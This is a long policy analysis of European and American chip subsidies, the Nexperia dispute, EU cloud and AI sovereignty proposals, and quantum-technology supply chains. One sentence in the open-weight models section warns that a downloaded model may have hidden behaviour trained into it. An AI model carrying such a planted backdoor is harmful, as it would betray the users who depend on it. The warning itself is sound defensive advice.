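Trade figures show which country goods come from but not who owns the factory. They also don't show that factories in three different countries all rely on machines from one company, so supply could have a single point of failure despite a reassuring index of 0.34. Because the figures cover only goods, they leave out services like design-software licences and machine maintenance. The Commission's index measures concentration by country. In an index of companies, TSMC's 70 percent of contract chipmaking would alone contribute 0.49, which is above 0.4.

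The Commission's chip monitoring system, SCAN, relies mainly on the same kind of customs data. *The European Chips Act* (Lotito, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament on the law's first three years, reports that information on materials, equipment, design tools, distributors and chip users remains fragmented. These are the parts of the supply chain where a single company is most likely to matter.

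### What the American CHIPS Act paid for

Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022. It set aside $39 billion to subsidise chip manufacturing and gave companies a tax credit worth 25 percent of their investment in factories, which Congress raised to 35 percent in July 2025. By January 2025 the Commerce Department had signed awards worth more than $33 billion. The largest were up to $7.9 billion for Intel, $6.6 billion for TSMC, about $6.2 billion for Micron and $4.7 billion for Samsung. Companies receive the money as they reach agreed milestones, so they had collected much less by then.

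Some of the factories are running. TSMC's first Arizona plant began volume production at the end of 2024, and in October 2025 Nvidia displayed the first wafer of its Blackwell AI processors made there. Intel announced the same month that its advanced Arizona factory was operating. In Ohio, Intel planned to start production in 2025 but has delayed it until at least 2030.

The law is only partly responsible for TSMC's Arizona plant. TSMC announced the plant in May 2020, two years before Congress acted, though the company was counting on government support. The subsidies and the tax credit probably made the project larger. TSMC now plans to spend $165 billion in Arizona and expects the finished site to hold about 30 percent of its capacity for the newest generations of chips, those at 2 nanometres and below.

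A chip factory in the United States can still depend on plants abroad. TSMC sent its early Arizona wafers to Taiwan for packaging, so a blockade of the island would have stopped finished AI processors from reaching American data centres. Amkor, a packaging company, broke ground on an Arizona plant in October 2025 and expects to begin production there in 2028.

In August 2025 the US government became one of Intel's largest shareholders. It took shares in place of $8.9 billion of support that it had promised but not yet paid, which gave it just under 10 percent of the company at $20.47 a share. Of that money, $5.7 billion came from the CHIPS Act award and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure military chips. The government took no seat on the board. It also gave up the right to reclaim $2.2 billion in earlier payments if Intel missed its commitments.

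Supporters of the deal can argue that taxpayers will share any gains, and that Intel is the only American-owned company trying to make leading-edge processors for other firms. But the deal added no money beyond what the government had already promised, and it removed conditions that tied the money to building factories. The government also now owns part of Intel while it sets tariffs, export licences and subsidies for Intel's competitors.

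### Europe's 20 percent target

The EU's Chips Act, which came into force on 21 September 2023, was meant to help double Europe's share of the world chip market to 20 percent by 2030. In April 2025 the European Court of Auditors found the strategy "very unlikely to be sufficient". It cited a July 2024 Commission forecast that the EU's share of market revenue would rise only from 9.8 percent in 2022 to 11.7 percent in 2030. Lotito reports that in September 2025 all 27 member states signed a declaration that called the target "unrealistic and too broad".

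The Commission's 2026 evaluation is more pessimistic than the forecast the auditors used. It expects European manufacturing capacity to grow by 38 percent by 2030, but capacity elsewhere to grow about as fast, which would leave the EU with roughly 8 percent of the total. Europe's share of revenue could fall, because most of its new capacity is for older types of chip that sell for less.

Market growth has also made the target harder to reach. European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026), a briefing updated on 28 October, puts world chip sales at $796 billion in 2025 and forecasts $1.91 trillion for 2027, mostly because of demand for AI hardware. A fifth of the market would grow from about $160 billion to about $380 billion over those two years. Europe could therefore lose share without closing any factories, because customers are spending more on chips that it doesn't make.

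By other measures, the act has had some success. By the time of its evaluation, the Commission had approved state aid for eleven factory projects worth more than €32 billion in public and private money. It calculates that investment in chip factories has averaged €8.5 billion a year, about five times the earlier level. A study it commissioned in 2024 estimated that Europe's share would have fallen from 8.5 percent to 5.9 percent without the act. That estimate depends on guessing what companies would have built without subsidies, but it is plausible because Asian countries and the United States were also paying for factories.

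The largest project is the European Semiconductor Manufacturing Company in Dresden, which TSMC leads with Bosch, Infineon and NXP. It should start production in late 2027 and reach full capacity in 2029. It will make chips of 12 to 28 nanometres for carmakers and machine builders, not processors for training frontier AI. It has promised to put EU and German orders first in a shortage.

Intel, by contrast, announced plans in March 2022 for a factory in Magdeburg to make 1.5-nanometre chips, and the German government offered €10 billion in subsidies. Intel paused the project in September 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025. The European Commission attributes the cancellation partly to Intel's losses and a new chief executive, and partly to a lack of committed customers in Europe for such advanced chips. The subsidy would have helped with construction costs but couldn't secure customers.

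The act also created a label for "design centres of excellence", but it brought no money or faster permits. Commission officials concluded that the label had no real value and never put it into effect.

### What the crisis tools did in the Nexperia dispute

The 2023 act gives the EU emergency powers for chip shortages. The Council, which represents member states, can activate a "crisis stage" if the Commission proposes one. The Commission can then demand information from chip companies, order certain subsidised factories to put critical customers first, or buy chips on behalf of several governments. Europe had a serious chip shortage two years after the act came into force, but the Council didn't activate the crisis stage.

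The shortage began with Nexperia, a company in the Dutch city of Nijmegen that makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it in 2019. In September 2025, as the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies such as Wingtech, the Dutch government invoked the Goods Availability Act, which let it block or reverse Nexperia's decisions while production continued, Euronews (2025) reported. Officials called the step "highly exceptional" and said they wanted to be sure of Nexperia's chips in an emergency.

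Beijing responded by blocking exports of Nexperia chips packaged in Dongguan, China, and carmakers ran short. The shortage eased after both governments reversed their measures, according to *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*, a Reuters report in The Standard. Meanwhile, a Dutch court had removed Wingtech's control of the company.

The EU's role was mostly to gather information. The Commission set up a task force of experts from eight member states to analyse the situation, because coordinating all 27 would have been too slow. The Commission says that disruptions since 2023 have not qualified as crises because, for example, they affected sectors outside the act's list, which includes transport, energy and health but not car manufacturing.

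The emergency tools would have been little help even if the Council had activated them. Priority orders can bind only factories with a special status, and the Commission granted that status to the first four factories in October 2025, in the middle of the dispute. Those of the four that could face such orders won't be operating until 2028, and the Commission hadn't adopted the detailed rules either. Joint purchasing couldn't have released chips that China refused to export. The power to demand information was ready, but officials could use it only after the Council had declared a crisis, and they needed the information to decide whether there was one.

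The Nexperia dispute centred on ownership and packaging, which trade statistics describe poorly. About 70 percent of the company's shipments had come from a single packaging plant in Dongguan, the head of its Chinese unit told Yicai Global (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, 2026). Nexperia's chips are far from the leading edge, so a country that secured its supply of AI processors would still be exposed to this kind of shortage.

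The intervention may have hastened the move of Nexperia's operations to China. Reuters reports that the Dutch state said it acted to prevent that move. The Dutch parent stopped supplying wafers directly to its Chinese plants in 2025, and the Chinese unit then found local suppliers. In November 2026 the unit's chief executive said it had a complete Chinese supply chain and had cut delivery times for some parts from 12–16 weeks to 4–6 weeks, according to ABC Color's *Nexperia China asegura que cadena local de producción de chips abarca todos* (2026). He has an interest in saying so, and the unit was still moving existing products to the new system. Wingtech might also have moved production without the intervention. A Dutch court found signs that Nexperia's director had changed strategy without consulting fellow board members as sanctions approached, according to Automotive Logistics' *Semiconductor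 supply chain disruption*.

The same court described the company's production chain as "seriously disrupted". It ordered an investigation into Nexperia's management and kept its own measures in place in the meantime, according to the law firm CMS. In November 2026 Nexperia sued Wingtech and its founder for $2 billion, according to Wingtech. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* that Wingtech has rejected a plan that would give it the Chinese business and leave it a minority stake in the rest, calling the plan in effect an expropriation. The Amsterdam court then put new restrictions on Wingtech, as Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) reported on 16 November. More than a year after the government stepped in, the two halves of the company were still in dispute.

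### What Chips Act 2.0 would change

On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed Chips Act 2.0 to replace the 2023 act, which concentrated on helping companies build factories. The new act would also try to find customers for those companies.

The proposal would set up "demand accelerators" to bring chipmakers together with buyers in industries such as cars, defence and cloud computing, and encourage public bodies to buy new European chips early. Public buyers could also consider security of supply alongside price when buying equipment for essential services. A power company buying smart meters, for example, could prefer a bid whose chips came from several countries over a cheaper one that relied on a single foreign plant. The Commission would extend eligibility for state aid beyond chip factories to the rest of the supply chain, including chip design, speciality materials, equipment and packaging.

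It would also support "strategic projects", including a factory for leading-edge AI chips. Blancato (2026), in *EU Tech Sovereignty Package*, a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, gives an estimate of €120 billion in public and private investment for the act's leading-edge aims. Finding customers may again be harder than building the plant. The Commission expects new European data centres to create demand for AI chips, but data centres usually buy finished processors from designers like Nvidia, and the designer chooses the factory. The number of European data centres could therefore grow without bringing any orders to a European plant.

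Under the proposal, the Commission could ask individual companies for information after an alert, before a crisis is declared. It lacked this power in the Nexperia dispute. In November 2025, member states rehearsed a fictional shortage and similarly concluded that officials need a mandate to collect precise data to prevent a crisis. The proposal keeps a formal crisis stage for serious shortages, and the Commission has promised a plan for managing chip crises by mid-2027.

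An exemption in the proposed monitoring system could undermine the rest of it. Companies that share information through a new supply-chain platform would not have to answer the European Commission's individual requests, but they would share only aggregated data without commercially sensitive details. A company could join the platform and never have to reveal that 70 percent of its goods passed through one plant, the kind of fact the Commission needed in 2025. Parliament and the Council could fix this by limiting the exemption to requests for information already available on the platform.

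The Commission's draft Chips Act 2.0 was still far from becoming law in early December 2026. It went to Parliament's industry committee, according to European Parliament Research's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026), and Oliver Schenk, a German conservative, is Parliament's lead negotiator. On 9 November, negotiations between Parliament and the Council were still to come, according to Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026). Until they agree on a text, the 2023 act remains in force.

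The proposal also leaves the biggest funding questions to talks on the EU's next budget, according to Brans (2026), in *Chips Act 2.0 Puts Demand at Center of Europe’s Semiconductor Strategy*. The Commission wants to pay for the act from 2028 out of a general competitiveness fund that also covers defence research. On 2 December the Committee of the Regions, an advisory body of local and regional politicians, asked for a separate chip budget inside that fund, according to OTS's *Regionen fordern Zwölf-Monats-Frist und eigenes Halbleiterbudget für Chips Act 2.0* (2026). It wants new money, not money taken from research or poorer regions, and a twelve-month deadline for permits.

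It has become less clear whether the EU still aims to meet its 20 percent target. An Austrian official involved in chip policy told the news agency APA that the target was unrealistic from the start and that the EU no longer pursues it, according to News.at. But the Commission's proposal still presents the act as a way to help deliver the 2030 target.

### Are the subsidies worth it?

Critics of chip subsidies warn of a race in which governments pay more and more for the same factories. The same race can happen within Europe, because national governments fund the factories and the Commission can approve or refuse the subsidies but not choose the technology or the location. The Commission's own evaluation warns of subsidy races and a patchwork of national projects. Supporters reply that Europe would be worse off if it stopped while others continued, and the estimate of 5.9 percent supports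 that. Both sides can be right, since Europe may have needed €32 billion of projects just to stay at about 8 percent. A government that cares about resilience should focus less on that percentage and more on which chips its hospitals and power grids couldn't get in an emergency.

Cost is a stronger objection. The Commission cites an estimate that a factory costs 45 percent more to build in the EU than in Taiwan. Supporters see the extra cost as insurance against shortages. In 2021, when chips were short, Germany's car output was 34 percent below its 2019 level and the lowest since 1975, although the pandemic caused some of that fall. But carmakers could stockpile simple chips like Nexperia's, which are cheap and keep for years, and several months' supply would cost far less than a new plant. Stockpiling works badly for AI processors, which are expensive and go out of date quickly. The case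 for subsidising a local factory is therefore stronger for the most advanced chips, but Europe has the least experience and the fewest customers in that part of the market.

Trading partners might also retaliate. *EU* (2026), from the trade-monitoring service Global Trade Alert, lists three parts of Chips Act 2.0 as likely to harm foreign suppliers, including an incentive to use local content. Blancato writes that the Commission omitted a firm "Buy European" rule from its wider technology package, mainly from the companion law on cloud computing, to avoid American retaliation. The Nexperia case suggests that the risk depends on the type of measure. China blocked exports after the Dutch government took powers over the Chinese-owned company, a far more direct challenge than paying for a factory in Dresden.

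Which chips Europe should subsidise depends on which risk it wants to reduce. In January 2026 the European Parliament asked for the new chips act to prioritise advanced AI chips. The Committee of the Regions wants the EU to look beyond the most advanced chips, because Europe's established strengths do most to protect its main industries. Chips made in Dresden will help carmakers if they lose their Asian suppliers, but won't help a European AI developer that loses access to TSMC. Blancato expects the act to raise European manufacturing only modestly, because the EU's share has stayed between 8 and 10 percent since the 1990s, and thinks it is more likely to strengthen the design of specialised AI chips.

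The member states' declaration of September 2025 suggests another approach, making Europe indispensable at a few points in the chain instead of trying to produce everything. ASML shows this is possible, and it costs less than building factories for every kind of chip. But a threat to withhold machines deters others only if they believe it, and carrying it out would cost ASML sales. Chinese chipmakers were major ASML customers in 2025, yet Beijing still blocked Nexperia's exports.

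## Should governments and companies be made to rely less on foreign AI and cloud suppliers?

Governments have good reason to insist on suppliers free of foreign control for the small share of public services that couldn't tolerate a shutdown or a foreign demand for their data. The case for forcing companies in general to switch is much weaker, because many would have no equivalent supplier to switch to. As of 3 December 2026, the EU had proposed but not adopted rules for public cloud contracts, and had announced but not published a law that could make companies diversify.

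### The cut-off argument and the cases behind it

Most European organisations that rent computers or AI models do so from American companies. According to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), the draft law on public contracts, three companies from outside the EU control more than 70 percent of the European cloud market. European providers' share fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has not recovered.

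An American provider must obey American law wherever its computers are. Under the CLOUD Act, in force since 2018, American authorities can compel it to hand over data that it stores in Europe. The American government can also order it to stop serving a customer. A hospital that lost its records system through such an order could not rely on its contract, because the supplier would be obeying the law. The hospital would also lose access to backups in the same company's other buildings. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, told reporters in June that providers of critical services should not hold a "kill switch" over European data.

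The clearest case involving frontier AI came on 12 June 2026. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response To US AI Bans* reports that the US Department of Commerce barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using two of Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. European customers got no notice and could not appeal.

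The suspension has since ended, and Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. The episode shows that Washington can withdraw a model overnight, but it is poor evidence of how much damage that would do. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only three days before the order, so few organisations could have come to depend on it. American customers also lost the models, so buying from a domestic company did not protect them.

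Older cases involve ordinary software. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost his Microsoft email account after President Trump sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. Key4biz's *Cloud e AI, la bozza di relazione congiunta all'Europarlamento* quotes Reinier van Lanschot, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, apparently referring to this case when he asked whether a ministry, a hospital or a grid operator would be next after "a court today". EU sanctions can also disrupt services outside Europe. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU sanctioned the refiner. Microsoft restored the service within days, after Nayara went to court.

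There is less evidence of foreign governments taking data, partly because orders to hand it over are often secret. A Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry in June 2025 that he couldn't guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French public data held by the company, but said this had never happened.

### More data centres

The Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission proposed on 3 June 2026 alongside Chips Act 2.0, combines industrial policy for data centres with a sovereignty requirement for public contracts. The Commission aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and to meet the EU's needs by 2035. In March, Virkkunen was still promising to triple capacity by 2030 (*Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*, 2026). Blancato puts current capacity at 12 gigawatts and expected capacity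 at 32 to 60. Tripling would give 36 gigawatts, close to the bottom of that range.

Member states would have to set up acceleration zones, where officials would decide on permits within 12 months. The Commission could designate some sites as strategic projects, partly to spread them beyond Frankfurt, Paris, Amsterdam and Dublin, which account for 65 percent of the EU market, according to Akin's *EU Tech Package Unveiled* (2026). The most valuable provision for AI developers may be a label for "frontier AI priority projects", which would help them get time on publicly funded computers.

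Foreign companies could also build in the zones. Blancato warns that without a rule favouring European firms, the zones could entrench the American providers, which are already spending hundreds of billions on data centres in Europe and elsewhere. Europe would then have more computers on its territory but no more control over them, because a foreign government could still order the parent company to interrupt a service.

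### The four sovereignty levels

The draft's sovereignty framework deals with control more directly. Public bodies would assess what could go wrong if a foreign state interfered with each activity, then buy cloud services at a matching "Union assurance level". Every public cloud contract would need at least level 1, and activities that matter for public order would need level 2, 3 or 4. The table gives the requirements and shares reported by Mondaq. The figure for level 3 is what remains after subtracting the others.

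| Level | Main requirements | Share of public-sector workloads | Who could qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU | About 70% | Most providers, including the large American ones |
| 2 | Staff and equipment in the EU, a European security certificate, and safeguards against foreign data access, sanctions and trade controls | About 20% | European providers, and American ones that wall off their European business |
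| 3 | Ownership and control within the EU | About 9% | European providers, and those from countries the Commission recognises |
| 4 | European control of the provider and of all its software, without exceptions | About 1% | European-controlled providers only |

Only about a tenth of public workloads would therefore be closed to American companies acting alone. Virkkunen has conceded that American companies would find it very difficult to reach the highest levels while the CLOUD Act remains in force. Even for that tenth, services may be hard to certify soon, because levels 2 and 4 require a European cloud security certificate that the EU has been working on for years and had not adopted by June.

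The Commission could recognise a foreign country for level 3 if the EU accepts its data-protection law as adequate, if it keeps its market open to European cloud providers, and if its government can't compel providers to disrupt a service. Britain, Japan and Switzerland, which the Commission consulted while drafting the proposal, already meet the first condition. The last condition is harder to meet because almost any government with a sanctions law can order a company to stop serving somebody, so a strict reading might exclude every country.

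An American company could also reach the higher levels through a European partner. S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defence company Thales, offers Google's cloud technology this way. Mondaq treats such a venture as a realistic route to level 3, while Blancato mentions ventures with a European majority owner only at level 2. The difference matters commercially because level 3 is the larger part of the market that American companies would otherwise lose.

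The levels would protect AI users less than they would protect data. They apply to cloud services, so they would cover a model only if it reached the customer as one. The NIS2 directive leaves the same uncertainty about whether a model is covered. Suppose a French hospital used an American model through a European cloud company that met level 3. The patients' records would be out of the US government's reach, but an order like the one in June could still force the developer to withdraw the model. Level 4, which requires European control over the design and maintenance of the software, might prevent this, but it would cover only about 1 percent of workloads.

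Buyers of cloud services and AI systems would also have to give credit for "Union added value", such as research or manufacturing in Europe. This credit would be worth at most 15 of a bid's 120 points. It might decide a close contest, but a European bidder with a clearly worse product would still lose.

### Where the cloud proposal stands

Two committees of the European Parliament share responsibility for the draft. On 11 November 2026 their lead negotiators, van Lanschot and the Spanish conservative Diego Solier, presented a joint draft report. It is not Parliament's final position, and the committees were due to discuss it on 1 December. According to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026), the two warn that the Commission's version risks "label shopping", in which a provider seeks its certificate wherever the checks are easiest.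 Blancato similarly criticises leaving enforcement to member states. The draft report calls for common standards, accredited auditors and a single EU list of which sectors need which level, instead of letting each state decide.

The largest change in the European Parliament's draft report concerns private companies. The Commission's proposal would bind public bodies, but its procurement rules leave out publicly owned utilities, according to Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*. Private operators could choose to assess their own dependence, though the Commission might later require some critical sectors to do so. This gap is odd because the law's supporters use power grids to argue for it. The draft report would also require private operators in NIS2's most critical sectors to make the assessment. The amendment, as quoted in techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched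 by Rapporteurs*, would apply the resulting requirements only to the critical activity. An electricity company might need a level 3 cloud to balance the grid but could host its payroll on any cloud.

Member states had not agreed a position when their telecommunications ministers met on 1 December. Infostart's *Uniós biztos* (2026) reports that Virkkunen welcomed constructive progress on the cloud proposal, but the agreement reached that day was on satellite services. Blancato reports that France wants to give preference to European suppliers, while Germany wants more openness. Akin expects adoption in 2027.

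### A duty to use several suppliers

On 5 June 2026, two days after the Commission proposed the cloud rules, Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič called for a "diversification instrument" that would apply to companies directly. Firms in sensitive sectors would have to use at least three suppliers, according to *EU trade chief wants a new tool to break Europe's dependence* (Stan, 2026). He took the idea from the Energy Union, the EU policy that pushed companies to find alternatives to Russian gas.

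The Commission opened a four-week call for evidence on 30 September. It has since named the instrument DiversifyEU and might present it on 9 December, according to UA.News' *EU business opposes plan to diversify supplies away from China*. Officials were considering tariffs, or making access to public contracts and subsidies depend on diversification. No text had appeared by 3 December, so the sectors the instrument would cover were not publicly known. Šefčovič named chips and rare earths in June, and carmakers have written to the Commission about semiconductors. Public accounts of the plan don't mention AI services or quantum technologies.

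The European carmakers' association objected that there was little or no alternative supply of rare earths, magnets and some semiconductors. Nokia and Ikea were among the companies that warned of higher costs. Antena 3's *Bruxelles-ul pregătește un instrument împotriva dependenței de China* quotes Luisa Santos of the employers' federation BusinessEurope, who wants the rules confined to goods that other states have used as weapons and sees no need to cover Chinese household appliances. Šefčovič had already argued that companies should build the "cost of resilience" into their business models. He recalled that investments in gas terminals and pipeline connections had also been unpopular, because Russian gas was cheaper.

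The gas comparison supports paying for alternatives before a crisis, but it exaggerates how easily a company could use them. Norwegian gas burns in the same boiler as Russian gas, but switching to another chip or AI model requires redesign or testing first.

If the instrument did cover AI, its effect would depend on whether officials counted suppliers or supplier countries. A bank that used Amazon, Microsoft and Google would have three suppliers, all subject to the US government. The Commission's consultation described the problem as dependence on a single supplier country. Counting countries is a better test of exposure to a political cut-off, but it would be far more expensive to meet, because companies would have to find capable suppliers outside the United States.

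### The Industrial Accelerator Act

The Commission proposed the Industrial Accelerator Act on 4 March 2026 to favour European and low-carbon products in public contracts and subsidies. It covers sectors including steel, cement, aluminium, cars and clean-energy technologies. According to Fakti.bg's *EP to vote in December on “Made in Europe”*, the act would set conditions on foreign investments above €100 million in a strategic sector where one non-EU country controls more than 40 percent of world production capacity. At least half of the jobs would have to go to EU citizens, and the investor would have to bring technology, know-how and local content.

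The act's named sectors don't include AI, advanced chips or quantum technologies. The Commission deliberately left out data centres because it wrote the act for factories, and it put its data-centre measures in the cloud proposal. Members of Parliament have proposed amendments, but the disputes reported in the press by early December were about cars and partner countries, not about extending the act to digital technology.

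Adding advanced chips would be awkward because the conditions could then apply to TSMC's subsidised plant in Dresden, as Taiwan's share of contract chipmaking is well above 40 percent. TSMC could accept rules on hiring more easily than rules on sharing know-how, which is the main thing it has to protect. A threshold for production capacity hardly makes sense for cloud services.

The act was still a proposal in early December, and Parliament had tentatively scheduled a plenary vote for 14 December. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU split over partners in ‘Made in Europe’ rules* reports that industry ministers discussed the act on 3 December and that Ireland, which chairs the Council, wanted a common position on 9 December. France opposed counting Japanese and South Korean components as European, while other states wanted to include countries that have trade agreements with the EU. Europa Press' *Els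 27 apuren les negociacions per pactar la preferència industrial europea* reports that Stéphane Séjourné, the commissioner for industry, wants to admit partners on the basis of reciprocity. The cloud proposal uses a similar condition for level 3, so a deal on car parts could set a precedent for cloud services.

### Japan and South Korea

Japan has mostly paid for domestic alternatives without shutting out foreign suppliers. Under its Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022, the government listed cloud software and semiconductors among the products whose supply it wants to secure, and it has subsidised Japanese companies such as Sakura Internet to buy AI processors. The government's first cloud suppliers were all American. In 2023 it added Sakura on condition that the company met the technical requirements by March 2026. Since May 2024, operators in critical sectors have also had to submit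 plans for important equipment and outsourced maintenance for government screening, which lets officials object to a risky contract without banning all suppliers from a particular country.

South Korea's security certificate for public-sector cloud services originally required providers to keep government data physically separate from other customers' data, which in practice kept American companies out. American trade officials complained about the rule for years. In 2023 the government divided public systems into three risk grades and relaxed the requirement for the lowest. Microsoft qualified for that grade in December 2024, and Google and Amazon followed in 2025. This is close to the EU's proposed position, with foreign companies serving the least sensitive systems. In August 2025 the Korean government also chose five teams to develop Korean AI models with public support.

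### The costs of relying on domestic suppliers

European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen estimates that "tech sovereignty" needs at least €500 billion of investment, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. That figure covers far more than the cloud rules, and private investors would provide part of it. For public buyers, the Commission expects cheaper IT systems and faster purchasing to offset the cost. Santos argues, by contrast, that companies choose their present suppliers for the best combination of product, price and performance. She may underrate how hard it is to leave a cloud provider, even for customers who would choose differently today. But European providers are much smaller and pay more for energy than American ones do at home, so higher prices seem likely at first.

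Quality may matter more than price. American companies make the most capable models, so a public body restricted to European ones could get worse results. A doctor can correct a clumsy discharge note, but a weaker model monitoring a hospital's network might miss an intrusion. Criminals attack hospitals far more often than foreign governments cut off their AI or cloud services.

Supporters answer that European companies will stay behind unless they get customers. Van Lanschot says they are asking for customers, not subsidies. This is the best economic argument for the levels, since a provider with steady contracts can spread its costs and improve. But a tenth of public workloads, divided among several European providers and 27 countries, may be too small for any of them to reach the necessary scale. The negotiators' extension to private operators would enlarge that market, but those operators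 would have less choice.

Trading partners may also retaliate. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that several stakeholders, mostly from outside the EU, consider the proposal discriminatory. Global Trade Alert lists four of the proposal's measures as likely to harm foreign suppliers. The Commission maintains that the proposal respects the EU's international commitments. The United States has strong leverage because European data centres run mainly on American-designed chips, so a dispute over cloud contracts could threaten the supply of equipment a European cloud needs.

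Finally, a service could be European on paper only. A joint venture can have a European majority owner and European staff and still depend on an American company for software updates. If it were cut off, it might run for months, but without security fixes it would become steadily easier to attack. Auditors can easily check ownership, but a better test would be whether the provider could run the service safely for a year without help from abroad. The draft's level 2 requirement to guarantee continuity comes close to this, and regulators could make providers prove it in a drill.

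### Milder means

The EU already has rules to make switching easier. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to help customers move to a rival, and will ban switching charges from January 2027. The Commission accepts that the Act doesn't create those rivals. In November 2025 it opened three investigations into cloud computing under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms, but by June 2026 it had not made any cloud provider subject to that law's special duties. A right to export data on request also won't help if the provider stops responding, so customers need to have a recent copy elsewhere before an emergency.

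Using several suppliers protects against one of them failing, raising prices or getting into a dispute with the customer. Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026) notes that the Commission's draft encourages public bodies to do this. This approach protects against a foreign government only if the suppliers answer to different governments, and it does not stop any of them from handing over the data it holds. Each extra supplier also gives attackers another way in.

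Open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, offer the strongest protection against a cut-off. Nobody can switch off a copy on the user's own computers, and patients' data stays on site. But the user needs its own processors and engineers, and gets no further improvements if the developer stops publishing. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so some political risk remains. Chinese authorities can't disable a downloaded copy, but the user has to check that nobody trained hidden behaviour into it.

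The hospital in the earlier example could combine these. It would use the American model every day, keep its records with a European provider, and store an open-weight model on its own servers as a standby. Twice a year, staff would switch to the standby for a day and count the mistakes. This preparation would have been enough for an event like the one on 12 June, and it is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the better model permanently.

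Governments could require any operator whose failure would harm other people to keep a standby service and practise switching to it, whichever country its suppliers come from. DORA, which requires banks to have exit plans, is a precedent. An operator that failed the drill would have a specific reason to change suppliers, while one that passed could keep the foreign service it prefers. The standby only protects against interruption. State secrets and other data that a foreign court must never reach still need a hosting provider outside that court's jurisdiction, and for such data the stricter sovereignty levels are worth their cost.

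## Is it too early to legislate for quantum technologies?

It is too early to supervise most quantum technologies as critical infrastructure, because almost nothing would stop today if they failed. It isn't too early to fund research, map suppliers or screen takeovers, since a country can lose its quantum companies before their products become useful. Post-quantum cryptography is already urgent, because it protects data that spies can steal today. The EU's proposed Quantum Act would cover all of this in one law, though the parts need different timetables.

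### What would fail today

| Technology | What would stop | What a country could lose by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic clocks | Satellite navigation, and the timing signals that phone networks, power grids and stock exchanges take from it | Little, since the clocks are in service and existing laws cover their main users |
| Other quantum sensors | A few surveys and military trials | Suppliers and skills for navigation without satellites |
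| Quantum computers | Research projects and commercial experiments | Companies, patents and specialist suppliers |
| Quantum communication links | A small number of connections, whose users could fall back on ordinary encryption | A share of a market that may stay small |

Atomic clocks meet the harm test more clearly than frontier AI does. On 26 January 2016 a software fault on the ground made several GPS satellites broadcast a time that was wrong by 13 millionths of a second. The fault lasted about half a day, set off alarms in telephone networks and disrupted digital radio. A year later the European Space Agency disclosed that nine clocks on Galileo navigation satellites had failed, but users noticed nothing because each satellite carries four. The remedies are spare clocks and a second source of time on the ground. Regulators can require both under the rules for telephone networks and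 power grids, without a law specific to quantum technologies.

Nobody depends on quantum computers as infrastructure. Companies rent time on them to experiment, and ordinary computers still do the useful work. Errors are the main obstacle to making quantum computers useful. To address this, engineers combine many physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, into one "logical" qubit that corrects errors as it runs. The European Commission aims for 100 logical qubits by about 2030, thousands on each type of machine in 2035 and a European quantum internet from 2040, according to El Español's *Quantum Act* (2026). Legislators writing a licensing law for quantum computers today would have to guess which of several rival designs will succeed and what customers will do with it.

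Security agencies are sceptical of quantum communication links. The US National Security Agency advises against using them to protect national security systems. The French, German, Dutch and Swedish agencies said in January 2024 that post-quantum cryptography should come first.

### What a quantum computer is made from

Quantum computers have their own supply chain, and its chokepoints vary by design. Machines built from superconducting circuits run at about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero. Bluefors, a Finnish company, is the leading maker of the refrigerators that reach this temperature. The refrigerators need helium-3, a rare gas that comes mostly from the decay of tritium, which the United States and Russia made for nuclear weapons. Europe therefore leads in the equipment but does not control the gas. Supply is so tight that in September 2025 Bluefors agreed to buy up to 10,000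 litres a year from Interlune, an American start-up that hopes to mine it on the Moon.

Machines that store information in trapped ions or single atoms depend more on lasers, which must be extremely stable and tuned to a particular element. European firms such as Toptica in Germany are strong in these lasers. Almost every design also needs control electronics to send precisely timed pulses to the qubits and read the results. Makers include Qblox in the Netherlands, Zurich Instruments in Switzerland, Quantum Machines in Israel and Keysight in the United States. Much of this equipment contains programmable chips from American companies, so a European control system, like a European data centre, can be vulnerable because it depends on American suppliers.

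Some materials used in quantum computers come from very few places. Brazil produces about nine-tenths of the world's niobium, a metal used in many superconducting circuits. Russian centrifuges long supplied much of the purified silicon-28 for designs that store information in silicon. A quantum computer uses so little of either material that a buyer could stockpile years of supply. Stockpiling helium-3 is much harder because it costs thousands of dollars a litre.

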